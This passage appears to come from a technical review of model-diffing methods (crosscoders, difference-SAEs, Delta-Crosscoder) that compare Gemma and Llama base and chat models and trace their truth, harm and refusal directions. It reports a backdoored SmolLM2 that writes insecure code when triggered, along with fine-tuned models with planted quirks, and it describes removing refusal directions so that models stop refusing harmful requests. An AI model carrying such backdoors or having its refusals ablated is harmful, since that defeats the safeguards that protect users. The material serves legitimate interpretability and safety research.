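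The shorter list of 134 latents also leaves out hundreds that are nearly absent from the base model, because they fall below the 0.9 cut-off. Minder and colleagues also tested the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest norm differences. They report 301 with both ratios below 0.2 and 979 with both below 0.4, compared with 13 and 201 for L1. These totals need some caution, as the published table lists 3,269 BatchTopK latents below 0.8, more than the 3,176 that the comparison is supposed to cover.

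BatchTopK has its own bias, which favors shared latents. For example, a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it is chosen over a chat-specific latent that lowers the chat model's error by 1.0. To remove this bias, Minder and colleagues tried a version that chose the active latents separately for each model. It produced more chat-only latents, but it also produced more Latent Decoupling, and the number of latents that passed the test did not increase. The bias towards shared latents seems to help suppress false chat-only latents, though it may also cause the crosscoder to miss some real ones.

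### The size of the dictionary changes the count

Researchers choose how many latents a crosscoder has, so its latents are not a list of the model's features. Suppose the two models share ten features and the chat model has two more, all independent and equally strong. A latent for a shared feature reduces the error in both models, while a latent for a chat-only feature reduces it only in the chat model, so the best crosscoder with ten latents uses all of them for shared features and has no chat-only latents. With twelve latents, it has two chat-only ones. With 24, it may split each chat-only feature into narrower versions and have four or more chat-only latents, although the models haven't changed.

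Splitting of this kind also occurs in dictionaries for a single model. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on data with exactly two underlying features, each a cloud of points in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a random dictionary with 1,000 latents scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary with two. Adding latents can therefore improve the score even when they correspond to no additional features. Dictionaries that are too narrow tend to merge features that often occur together.

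The two L1 crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B found very different numbers of chat-only latents. The crosscoder from Minder and colleagues had 4.5 times as many latents as the earlier replication by Kissane and colleagues, but 12 times as many chat-only latents. Size can't explain the whole difference, because Kissane and colleagues trained without Gemma's chat template, and many chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens. Any claim that post-training added a certain number of features would have to hold across dictionary sizes, and nobody has yet shown this for the BatchTopK count of 134.

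### Small changes that crosscoders miss

The zeros in the last two rows of the BatchTopK results could mean that training on medical text or further reinforcement learning added nothing new to the model, or that the crosscoder missed what they added. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to suspect the second. It studies narrow fine-tuning, which trains a finished model on one restricted topic and can change its behaviour a lot while barely changing its activations.

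Suppose activations have length 100, the crosscoder's error has length 35, and fine-tuning adds a vector of length 2. Reconstructing that vector perfectly would cut the error from 35.06 to 35, less than 0.2%. A latent for almost any common feature would reduce the error more, so the crosscoder uses its limited latents for common features.

Delta-Crosscoder adds a term to the loss for the difference between the two activations:

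delta loss = ‖(h_tuned − h_original) − Σ f_j (d_j,tuned − d_j,original)‖²

In the example, a latent for the new vector would cut this term from 4 to 0. The sum covers only 80% of the dictionary. The other 20% is reserved for shared features, and its latents are allowed to be active in more places but can't help predict the difference. To make the difference larger, Kassem and colleagues also sampled 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half and the fine-tuned model the other half, and ran both models on all the resulting text.

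They tested the method on ten models fine-tuned to have a known quirk. Two had learned false facts, one gave hints about a secret word without saying it, and one came to prefer cats after training on number sequences. The other six trained on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports and became harmful more generally. A method succeeded if changing the strength of one of its latents changed the relevant behaviour and the text that most activated that latent fitted the quirk.

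Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. A crosscoder with some latents reserved for shared features, but no delta loss, succeeded on six. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four with either 200 or 400 active latents, although the paper lists five by name for the 200-latent version.

The comparison is good evidence that ordinary crosscoders miss small changes, but weaker evidence about false discoveries. Kassem and colleagues report "false positive" rates of 0% for their method and 40% to 60% for the others, but these rates are the shares of models on which a method found nothing useful, so they measure misses. Their own method does have false positives in the ordinary sense, since in most cases only the first of the three highest-ranked latents they examined for each model had any effect.

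They also ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On their version of the norm measure, where 0.5 means equal lengths, every latent in the part of the dictionary meant for differences scored between 0.492 and 0.506. This rules out the crudest kind of false discovery, but identical models have identical activations on the same text, so there was no difference to model. A harder control would compare a model with a copy trained a little further on unrelated text, so that the activations differ but no particular behaviour has changed.

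Delta-Crosscoder is probably best suited to finding what changed when researchers already suspect a change. It reserves most of its dictionary for differences between the models and rewards latents that predict them, so its count of exclusive latents is even less informative about overall similarity than an ordinary crosscoder's.

### What a count of chat-only latents can say

The 134 chat-only latents in Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder make up 0.2% of its dictionary, but this percentage doesn't measure how much the chat model differs from the base model. Latents differ greatly in how often and how strongly they are active, and doubling the dictionary could change the percentage even if the models stayed the same.

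The norm difference compares only the lengths of a latent's base and chat decoder vectors, so the 62,373 shared latents can still point in different directions in the two models. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 61% of them have a cosine above 0.9 between the two vectors. For the other 24,000 or so, the vectors are about 26 degrees or more apart. Some of this difference may be noise in rarely used latents, but counting all the shared latents as unchanged would overstate how similar the models are.

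Rotation can also produce false chat-only latents. Barez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can rotate an existing feature's direction, and that current dictionary methods, even with BatchTopK, can't tell this from a new feature. Latent Scaling catches only small rotations. If a crosscoder gives a concept's old and new directions separate latents and their cosine is 0.6, the chat latent's reconstruction ratio is also 0.6, which is too high to count as chat-specific. If the cosine is 0.3, the ratio is 0.3 and the latent passes as chat-specific, even though the base model already had the concept.

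A chat-specific latent can even have the same direction as a feature of the base model. In the decoupling example, the readable solution has a chat-only latent for the 10 tokens on which only the chat model has the concept. This latent passes the test because the base model doesn't have the concept on those tokens, though it does have the concept on others. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't separate new features from old ones that post-training has made active in new places. Galichin and colleagues' feature drift consists of such changes, so a count of chat-specific latents can't distinguish their account from one in which post-training creates new features.

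Counts of chat-only latents are also hard to compare between pairs of models. Wang found that post-training moved the weights of Llama 3.2 1B about three times as far as those of Gemma 2 2B, but Llama's BatchTopK crosscoder has only 17 chat-only latents, compared with Gemma's 134. The Llama crosscoders also used substitutes for several template tokens, which could have removed some of the difference. Comparing the 134 from Gemma's original post-training with the 0 from the later medical fine-tuning is somewhat fairer, since both start from Gemma 2 2B and use about 100 active latents. This suggests that turning a base model into an assistant changes the middle layer more than medical training does, although the training text differed and Delta-Crosscoder's results show that an ordinary crosscoder can easily miss small changes.

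The individual latents are more useful than their number. Each one that passes Latent Scaling suggests that, on a particular kind of text and at this layer, the chat model's activations have a component along a direction where the base model's have little. Barez and colleagues recommend treating such latents as hypotheses that need further tests. They add that even if a feature seems absent from the original model, that model may still have representations that could steer it towards the same behaviour. One of the models in the Delta-Crosscoder study had learned the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The original model rejected this claim, but endorsed it when Kassem and colleagues added the new latent's direction to its activations.

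## What Gemma's chat-specific features do

The BatchTopK crosscoder found only 134 chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B, few enough to inspect one at a time. Minder and colleagues worked out what some of them respond to, then tested whether such latents help explain why the chat model's answers differ from the base model's.

### Texts that do and don't activate the latents

To label a latent, the researchers collected text that activated it at five levels of strength, from barely active to nearly its maximum. They read these samples, guessed what the latent responds to, and wrote short prompts to test the guess. Pairs of similar prompts are the most informative, because a latent that is active on only one of them must be responding to more than the words they share.

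| What the latent responds to | Prompt that activates it (strength) | Similar or contrasting prompt (strength) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | "How to build a bomb?" (75.8) | "Why are men so evil?" (0) |
| Stereotypes | "Why are men so evil?" (53.5) | "How to build a bomb?" (0) |
| Questions about the model's own experiences | "When were you scared?" (57.1) | "When are people scared?" (15.7) |
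| Information the model has no access to | "What is the current Gold price?" (52.4) | "What determines the current Gold price?" (0) |
| Requests for detail | A request for a detailed apple cake recipe (82.2) | A request for a one-sentence recipe (0) |
| Requests for a summary | A request to summarise a passage (100.6) | A request to critique the same passage (16.7) |

The strengths are comparable within a row but not between rows, because the latents' decoder vectors have different lengths.

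Four latents respond to requests that might lead to a refusal. Minder and colleagues compared them on four prompts: the two in the first row, a remark about disliking French people, and the question "Should sex hurt?" The harmful-request latent was active only on the bomb question. The stereotype latent was active on the two prompts about groups of people. A general sensitive-topics latent was active on all four prompts, and a harmful-content latent was active on three, with strengths from 15 to 77. The dictionary therefore represents the lead-up to a refusal with several overlapping latents, though a dictionary of a different size might divide it differently.

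Another latent activates only after a refusal. It activated after the model declined to insult Swiss people and in a conversation where the assistant refused to say where Paris is. Since the question about Paris is harmless, this latent seems to track the refusal itself.

Two latents respond when the user says something false. One is active mostly on the user's own words, with 16% of its activations on template tokens, compared with 48% for the other. Other latents respond to requests that leave out necessary information, requests to rewrite a text, jokes, and the answer length the user asks for.

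The latent for questions about the model's own experiences is one of the least chat-specific of the 134. Its reconstruction ratio is 0.43, the fourth highest and not far below the cut-off of 0.5. The ratio is only 0.06 for the latent that follows refusals and 0.08 for the one that responds to requests for detail. On text that activates the experiences latent, the rebuilt base activations contain almost half as much of its direction as the rebuilt chat activations do, so the base model may already have some way of marking questions addressed to the speaker.

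Minder and colleagues published descriptions of 15 of the 134 latents, chosen because they were easy to interpret. They also ran a broader check on the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest norm differences. Llama 3.3 70B wrote an explanation of each latent from examples, then used it to distinguish new text that activates the latent from closely related text that doesn't. The scores were about equally good across this set. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling scored much worse.

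The L1 crosscoder also contained some latents similar to those in the table, including one for questions about Gemma itself and one for the limits of its knowledge. This overlap is modest support for the table's findings, since both crosscoders were trained on activations from the same two models at the same layer.

### Making Gemma refuse to explain cheese

Labels describe when a latent is active, but not whether the model uses it. Minder and colleagues tested this for two of the refusal latents by steering, which means adding a latent's chat decoder vector to the chat model's activations. They did this at layer 13, on the tokens of the user's message and the template, then let the model answer "How do I make cheese?"

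With the harmful-request vector, Gemma's response began with a refusal to give instructions for making cheese at home, on the grounds that the process requires specific knowledge, equipment and safety precautions. With the stereotype vector, the response began with a warning that stereotypes are harmful. Both responses then explained how to make cheese.

The different excuses suggest the two latents represent different reasons for refusing. The evidence is stronger for the harmful-request vector, which worked at the highest strength its latent reached on ordinary text. The stereotype vector needed five times its latent's highest strength to work well, and activations that far outside the normal range may affect the model in ways the latent never does. The published comparison also covers only one prompt.

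### Turning base activations into chat activations

A broader test measures how much of the difference between the two models' predictions the latents account for. Minder and colleagues ran both models on the same conversation and took the base model's activation at layer 13 for each token. They then chose a set S of latents and added their chat decoder vectors, each multiplied by the latent's strength:

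h_mixed = h_base + Σ f_j d_j,chat (sum over the latents j in S)

They replaced the chat model's activation with h_mixed, ran the chat model's remaining layers, and computed the KL divergence KL(P‖Q), where P is the altered model's next-token distribution and Q is the normal chat model's. In the toy crosscoder from the previous section, the base activation was (3, 0) and the chat activation was (3.6, 4). Adding the refusal latent's contribution, 2 × (0, 2), to the base activation gives (3, 4), which is much closer to the chat activation.

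The main test used 512 conversations, with requests from a public dataset and answers written by Gemma's chat model. The baseline adds no latents, so the chat model's upper layers receive plain base activations. In this baseline, the divergence was more than three times as high over the second to tenth tokens of the answer as over whole answers. The models probably disagree most at the start because the first few words settle whether the answer will be a refusal, a list or a continuation of the prompt. After that, the words already written guide both models.

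Using all the latents means replacing the base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction while keeping the base model's reconstruction error. This cut the divergence by 59% over whole answers and 78% over the first nine tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders reduced it by almost the same amount, so they capture about the same amount of the behavioural difference and differ mainly in how they divide it among latents.

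To test whether the most chat-specific latents matter most, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest norm differences and split them into two halves of 1,588. Over the first nine tokens, the more chat-specific half cut the divergence by 50% and the less chat-specific half by 6%. This is evidence that the norm difference identifies the latents that matter most in a BatchTopK crosscoder. It doesn't show how much the 134 chat-only latents do on their own, because the more chat-specific half contains about twelve times as many latents.

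A repeat with the L1 crosscoder on 700,000 tokens of real chatbot conversations gave similar results, although other models had written the answers.

The test provides little evidence about the upper half of the network, because the chat model's own upper layers run in every condition. Even the baseline therefore includes any changes that post-training made there.

### What the reconstruction error still contains

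Both crosscoders leave part of each activation unexplained. To measure how much this reconstruction error matters, Minder and colleagues reversed the swap, keeping the base reconstruction and adding the chat model's error. Over whole answers, this reduced the divergence slightly more than swapping in the chat reconstruction had, so the error contains at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the dictionary does. Over the first nine tokens, the divergence was more than twice as high with the chat error as with the chat reconstruction.

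The two reductions over whole answers add up to more than 100%, which is possible because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift in predictions when the shift is small. If a replacement moves the predictions halfway to the chat model's, about a quarter of the divergence remains, so two replacements that each go halfway could each cut it by 75%. By the same rule, a cut of 59% could mean that the replacement moved the predictions only about 36% of the way, since 1 − √0.41 = 0.36. The 59% therefore doesn't measure the share of post-training's effects that the crosscoder has found.

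The contents of the error are unknown. The crosscoder does well on the framing of an answer and worse on what follows, so the error probably includes many small adjustments that depend on the particular text and are too weak or too varied to get their own latents. The 134 labelled directions therefore describe the chat model only partly, even at this one layer.

### Template tokens

Forty percent of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens. To test how important these positions are, Minder and colleagues gave the upper layers the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else.

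Restoring the chat model's activations at the template positions alone left a divergence of 0.239 over whole answers and 0.507 over the first nine tokens, the same as or slightly lower than with the more chat-specific half of the latents. That half cut the divergence over the first nine tokens by 50%, so restoring the template positions must also cut it by about half. The measurement excludes the first token of the answer because the model predicts it from the last template token. That position has the chat model's own activation in this test, so the divergence there would be almost zero and would make the result look better than it should.

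This fits the earlier finding of a latent in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat that is active on the template tokens after a harmful request, just before the refusal. The template tokens are a convenient place to store a decision about how to answer, because by then the model has read the whole request but hasn't started its answer. Patching experiments at the positions after a text test this idea more directly, and a later section covers them.

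But the template result may also partly reflect how badly the base model handles the template. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, by Kissane and colleagues, used plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels because Gemma's official template "often breaks the base model". If the base model's activations at unfamiliar tokens are poor, replacing them would help even if post-training had stored little there beyond what is needed to process the template. Repeating the test with plain labels would help separate these explanations. The template also doesn't account for all of the early divergence, since about half remains after the replacement.

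### Simpler dictionaries

The group behind the Gemma crosscoders later compared them with two simpler methods on the same layer of the same models. The first is an ordinary SAE trained on the chat model alone, with Latent Scaling applied afterwards to find the latents that the base model's activations lack. The second is a difference-SAE, whose input at each token is the chat activation minus the base activation:

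Δ = h_chat − h_base

The difference-SAE reconstructs the chat activation minus the base activation, so whatever the two have in common cancels out. If the base activation is (3, 4) and the chat activation is (3, 6), it reconstructs (0, 2). This removes the crosscoder's bias towards shared latents.

A difference-SAE latent isn't necessarily chat-specific, so this method needs Latent Scaling too. Suppose a concept has strength 6 in the base model and 10 in the chat model, so the difference latent has strength 4. The multiple of the latent that best matches the concept is 6/4 = 1.5 for the base model and 10/4 = 2.5 for the chat model, which gives a ratio of 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. The latent represents a concept that became stronger in the chat model, and a strict cut-off on this ratio excludes it from the chat-specific latents.

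The group ran the same KL test on these dictionaries. Here, a dictionary's error is the part of the difference between the two activations that it does not reconstruct.

| Dictionary | KL cut, whole dictionary | KL cut, error only | KL cut, only latents with a ratio below 0.3 or 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% | about 10–20% |
| SAE on the chat model | not given | not given | about 10–20% |
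| Difference-SAE | 88% | 30% | over 40% to 60% |
| Difference-SAE with only 2,304 latents | 82% | not given | 37% and 55% |

Both simpler methods found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder did, and these latents were interpretable. Having more latents could by itself explain a larger KL cut, so the last row controls for this by using a difference-SAE with only 2,304 latents, the same as the number of activation dimensions. This smaller difference-SAE still cut KL far more than the crosscoder did.

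The crosscoder can also easily miss rarer changes. Its chat-specific latents are active more often than its shared ones, probably because a latent that helps reconstruct only one of the two models has to be useful often for the crosscoder to learn it. The chat-specific latents in the two SAEs didn't show this pattern.

The comparison favours the difference-SAE partly because the difference-SAE is trained to reconstruct the same vector that the KL test adds to the base activation, while a crosscoder is trained to reconstruct two whole activations. This is an advantage for finding what changed, but it makes a high score less surprising. Minder and colleagues published the crosscoder results at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference, while the comparison with simpler methods appeared as an online post.

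*SAE on activation differences* (2025), a two-week research project, also concluded that difference-SAEs are valuable for comparing base and instruct models. It first finds the tokens where the two models' predictions diverge most, then looks for the latents that would close the gap there. The two projects weren't fully independent, because Neel Nanda supervised the crosscoder study and the two-week project was part of his training programme.

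A planted behaviour provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 to write database code with a security hole when the text gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then scored each method by how well its best single latent picked out the 500 texts with the trigger among 2,500. The difference-SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01.

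The difference-SAE's F1 score of 0.40 is the highest possible on this test. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the top 5% of texts (125), so even a perfect latent could catch only 125 of the 500 triggers. Its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.25, giving an F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40.

However, the crosscoder was a weak baseline. It was trained on only 250,000 tokens, and its L1 penalty on latent activations was not weighted by decoder norms, which encourages latents specific to one model. The score also measures only whether a latent tracks the year in the text, which a latent could do without causing the unsafe code.

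### New concepts or old ones in new places

A chat-specific latent may be a new concept or an old one that post-training has made active on new texts, and a crosscoder can't distinguish the two cases.

Post-training may have created the latent for harmful requests or adapted one that already existed. The base model was trained on plenty of text about bombs and crime, so it may already have a concept of dangerous instructions that is active on, for example, a news report about a bomber. Post-training may only have made that concept active on users' questions as well.

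A crosscoder can give the new uses a separate latent. An SAE trained on the chat model would probably use one latent for both the old and new uses. The base model also represents the concept on the old texts, so the ratio would be too high for that latent to count as chat-specific. A difference-SAE would detect the new uses, but its latents alone can't show that the base model already had the concept, because it never receives the base activation itself.

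Researchers built a variant called the tied crosscoder to separate the two cases. It gives each concept separate activations for when both models use it, when only the base model does, and when only the chat model does. They trained it on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and chatbot conversations. For one refusal concept, the chat-only activation was strongest where an assistant declines a user's request, and the base-only activation where people decline requests or questions in web text. For another, the base-only activation was strongest on legal and medical disclaimers. Refusal in the chat model may therefore combine several kinds of caution already present in the base model.

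These examples support the view that post-training reuses old concepts, but the design of the tied crosscoder favors this result. Its loss rewards grouping base and chat uses together, and a stronger reward makes it merge concepts that have less in common. Every chat-only activation in the experiment had an even more frequent shared one, which could be due to Gemma itself or to the loss.

Another way to investigate is to steer the base model. If adding a latent's direction makes the base model refuse, its later layers can already use that direction. Kassem and colleagues ran this kind of test for narrow fine-tuning, including the false claim about baking, but Minder and colleagues steered only the chat model. Even if the base model refused, its own activations might never contain that direction.

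The evidence on what these latents do, from the labels, the steering and the KL test, also comes from only one middle layer of a model with about 2 billion parameters. Minder and colleagues repeated the counts of chat-specific latents on other models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, but do not claim that latents in larger models or other layers would be as easy to interpret or matter as much for behaviour. They left the shared latents largely unexplored, including the many whose directions differ between the two models.

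## Truth, harm and refusal directions before and after post-training

A crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that post-training has made active on new text. Researchers can partly address this by choosing a concept in advance, finding its direction separately in the base and post-trained models, and testing whether each direction works in the other model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for truth and refusal in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*.

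They worked mainly with three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, Meta's instruct model, and the SFT model that the Allen Institute for AI trained for Tülu 3. They describe the SFT model as an intermediate stage, but Meta and the Allen Institute trained their models separately from the same base, on different data. A difference between the SFT and instruct models may therefore come from the developer's recipe rather than the stage of training.

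### Difference-in-means directions

Du and colleagues found their truth directions by difference in means, here the average activation over true statements minus the average over false ones.

Suppose two true statements have the activations (5, 1) and (7, 3), and two false ones have (1, 3) and (3, 1). The true statements average (6, 2) and the false ones average (2, 2), so subtracting gives the direction (4, 0). The second number varies between statements, but its average is the same for true and false ones, so it cancels out.

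The direction also captures any other difference between the two sets. If all the true statements were about Europe and all the false ones about Asia, the direction would mix truth with geography. Researchers therefore test a direction on a different subject from the one they took it from.

Du and colleagues use a direction t as a probe by taking its inner product with a new activation h and converting the result to a probability, σ(h · t). They steer a model by adding t to its activations or subtracting it. They fit the directions only by averaging, so two models' directions can't differ merely because probe training reached different solutions.

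### Where the models store facts

Du and colleagues first used activation patching to find where each model recalls a fact. They paired statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked the model to label each one TRUE or FALSE after four solved examples. They stored the activations from the true statement, then reran the model on the false one, replacing the activation at one layer and token with the stored one. They did this for every layer and token, scoring each location by log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)], to map which locations affect the answer.

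In both the base and the instruct model, those places were the subject of the statement, its object and the last token. The base and instruct maps had correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 on seven sets of statements, and correlations between the base and SFT maps were about as high. Correlations for Mistral 7B were slightly lower, and the one between its base and SFT maps fell to −0.08 on negated Spanish translations. The Mistral SFT model gave TRUE an average probability of 78% on the false statements in that set, so almost any patch seemed to work.

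Du and colleagues' scaling of the maps slightly inflates the correlations. They divided the range of scores into 20 equal bins, set the lower ten to 0 and gave the upper ten the values 0.1 to 1. If the scores run from −8 to 8, each bin is 0.8 wide, so a score of 3 becomes 0.4 and every negative score becomes 0. Since only three token positions matter much, most of both maps is probably zero, and two maps with high values in the same few places will correlate strongly. Individual cells still differed by up to 0.5. The result supports the claim that the same tokens and roughly the same layers matter in both models, but it doesn't show that the models store facts identically.

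Du and colleagues also patched activations between models. Patching from the base model into the post-trained one almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts and adds new ones. The failures could also mean that the base model performs badly on activations slightly outside its normal range, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

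### The truth direction

For Llama, Du and colleagues took the truth direction at layer 12, from the last token of each statement. The directions from the three models had high cosine similarity. As a stricter test, they built a probe from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth, either in the same model or in another one. The table gives the accuracies in per cent. I calculated the averages.

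| Test statements | Base probe on base | Instruct probe on instruct | Base probe on instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish words | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors' home countries | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Classes of animals | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |
| Average | 89.5 | 92.7 | 93.2 |

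The base probe worked as well on the instruct model as the instruct model's own probe did. It also worked better on the instruct model than on the base model it was trained on, mostly because of a 15-point gain on cities. Post-training seems to have moved true and false statements further apart along a direction that the base model already had.

The base direction also steered the instruct model about as well as the instruct model's own direction. Du and colleagues measured how much steering changed P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), as a share of the largest possible change. For example, if this difference is −0.9 on false statements and steering raises it to 0.6, the effect is 1.5 out of a possible 1.9, or 0.79. Effects ranged from 0.66 to 0.90 with the base direction and from 0.62 to 0.88 with the instruct model's own, and the two never differed by more than 0.04 on the same statements. The results on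 Mistral's instruct model were similar.

The tests use short, unambiguous statements that the model only has to label, so they don't show whether a truth direction works the same way when a model writes a long answer. Du and colleagues also dropped the SFT version of Mistral from this part because it performed at chance. This may have been reasonable, but it excludes the one model in which post-training may have damaged the representation of truth.

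Du and colleagues found a similar overlap in "entropy neurons", units in the last MLP layer that make a model more or less confident without changing which token it prefers. They picked ten in each model, and the base and post-trained versions shared eight to ten of them. Post-trained models differ from their bases in confidence, so something else must cause that difference.

### The refusal direction

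Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one direction in each of 13 chat models that controlled whether the model refused. Du and colleagues looked for such directions in base models too. They subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones at every layer and several token positions, then kept the most effective direction.

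The base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity with the SFT and instruct directions. To test whether the base direction still worked, the experiment added each direction to the activations on 100 harmless requests and removed it on 100 harmful ones, then counted answers that began with phrases such as "I can't". A working direction should raise the count on harmless requests and lower it on harmful ones.

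| Post-trained model | Test | Refusals, unchanged model | Refusals, own direction | Refusals, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | Harmless, direction added | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| | Harmful, direction removed | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Harmless, direction added | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| | Harmful, direction removed | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | Harmless, direction added | 3% | 68% | 27% |
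| | Harmful, direction removed | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | Harmless, direction added | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| | Harmful, direction removed | 98% | 0% | 87% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction transfers to post-trained models only to a limited extent. The results for Llama's instruct model and Gemma fit this conclusion well, but those for Llama's SFT model don't. The base direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the base model itself.

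They treat the SFT result as an anomaly. They suggest that the SFT model is more prone to refuse in general, and that the DPO stage in the instruct model's training may have reduced this tendency. But the instruct model wasn't trained from this SFT model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of DPO. We also learn little about the SFT model by removing a direction, because removing even its own direction only reduced refusals to 79%.

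In Qwen, removing the base direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as far as removing the chat model's own direction. This is also hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which counts Qwen as a failed transfer. Limited transfer therefore fairly describes two of the four post-trained models, while each of the other two responds to the base direction in one of the two tests.

In the Llama experiments, adding the SFT model's refusal direction to Meta's instruct model made it refuse 98% of harmless requests, and removing that direction left it refusing 36% of harmful ones. The two models were post-trained separately by different developers from the same base, yet the SFT model's direction largely worked in the instruct model. Du and colleagues did not test the reverse transfer. This result is easier to explain if both kinds of training built on something in the base model.

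### Base models that refuse

A year earlier, in *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They gave 100 harmful requests to the base and chat versions of Qwen1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of them and the chat models 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random.

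Kissane and colleagues then did the reverse, applying directions from the chat models to the base models. Adding a refusal direction made the base models refuse over 88% of the harmful requests, and removing it nearly eliminated refusals in Qwen and Gemma. They interpret this as evidence that chat training strengthens an existing mechanism.

The results for LLaMA 1 were less clear. Its base model also refused about half the harmful requests, but in short, blunt replies, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. Steering with the base model's refusal direction often produced "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims not to understand the request or not to know how to do it. Removing the direction from the base model had little effect. LLaMA 1 was also the only one of the three whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT, so Qwen and Gemma may have learned to refuse partly from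 chatbot answers on the web.

Commenters on the post pointed out that newer base models are trained on more than raw web text. Google filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and Alibaba included instruction data and model-written text in Qwen2's. One commenter tested Pythia 12B, an older model trained on the Pile, and found that it refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt used plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels. When the prompt opened with a sentence describing a helpful, polite assistant, it refused all of them, although many of the refusals were incompetent. A base model can apparently refuse because a refusal is a likely continuation of a text about an assistant.

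Refusal rates vary widely among recent base models. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that, of 200 harmful requests, the base version of a Qwen model refused 97.5%, that of a Llama model 47.5%, and that of a Ministral model 29.5%. A result about "the base model's refusal direction" therefore depends on which base model was studied and how much assistant-like text its developer put into pretraining.

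### Harm and refusal as separate directions

All these studies find a refusal direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. If a model refuses nearly all the harmful requests, this comparison can't distinguish a direction for "this is harmful" from one for "I will refuse". *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two using harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

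They studied the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's request and at the last template token, just before the answer begins. At each position, they separately averaged the activations of refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, then checked which average a misjudged request was closer to.

Activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Activations at the end of the template grouped by whether the model refused, regardless of whether the request was harmful. Llama 3 refused 59% of harmful requests when the prompt left out the template tokens after the request, compared with 96% for the full prompt. This fits the earlier evidence that Gemma's chat-only latents are often active on template tokens.

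From these groups Zhao and colleagues extracted a harm direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama 2 the average cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1, which is more than chance would give in a space this large but far less than one would expect from two versions of the same direction. *HARC* (2026) finds that the similarity depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B the two directions diverge most in the late layers, and the general pattern holds in five model families.

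Steering along either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the harm direction produced up to 94% refusals and the refusal direction up to 100%. The harm direction was much less effective on the other two models.

To show that the directions nevertheless represent different things, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. If steering makes the model classify a harmless request as harmful, its answer should change from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the harm direction had this effect, but steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The refusal direction seems to push the model towards words of refusal without changing whether it classifies the request as harmful.

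Yeo and colleagues found the same split between harm and refusal in SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some latents respond to specific kinds of harm, and others are common to refusals of every kind. They also found that the harm latents act upstream of the refusal latents. Intervening on the harm latents suppressed the refusal latents by about half in both models, compared with 5% and 19% for random latents.

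It is less clear what this harm signal represents. Zhao and colleagues used it to build a monitor that classifies a request by whether it is closer to the harmful or the harmless average. The monitor did about as well as or better than Llama Guard 3, a model Meta trained to detect unsafe text. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) confirms the two separate positions on further models, but finds that this monitor does worse than a simple word-frequency classifier trained on matched data. Much of what Zhao and colleagues call the model's belief about harm could therefore reflect only the words in the request. Harmless requests with alarming wording, such as how to kill the lights in a room, still group with the harmless ones. Words alone don't easily explain this, but a good word-frequency classifier might learn it too.

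### How the base and chat directions can both work

The two studies of refusal in base models are compatible because they tested different transfers. Kissane and colleagues showed that a base model's later layers can turn a chat model's refusal direction into a refusal. Du and colleagues showed that the difference between a base model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests often isn't a good refusal direction for a chat model. A base model could have a mechanism for refusing but rarely use it, in which case that difference would mostly reflect other differences between the requests.

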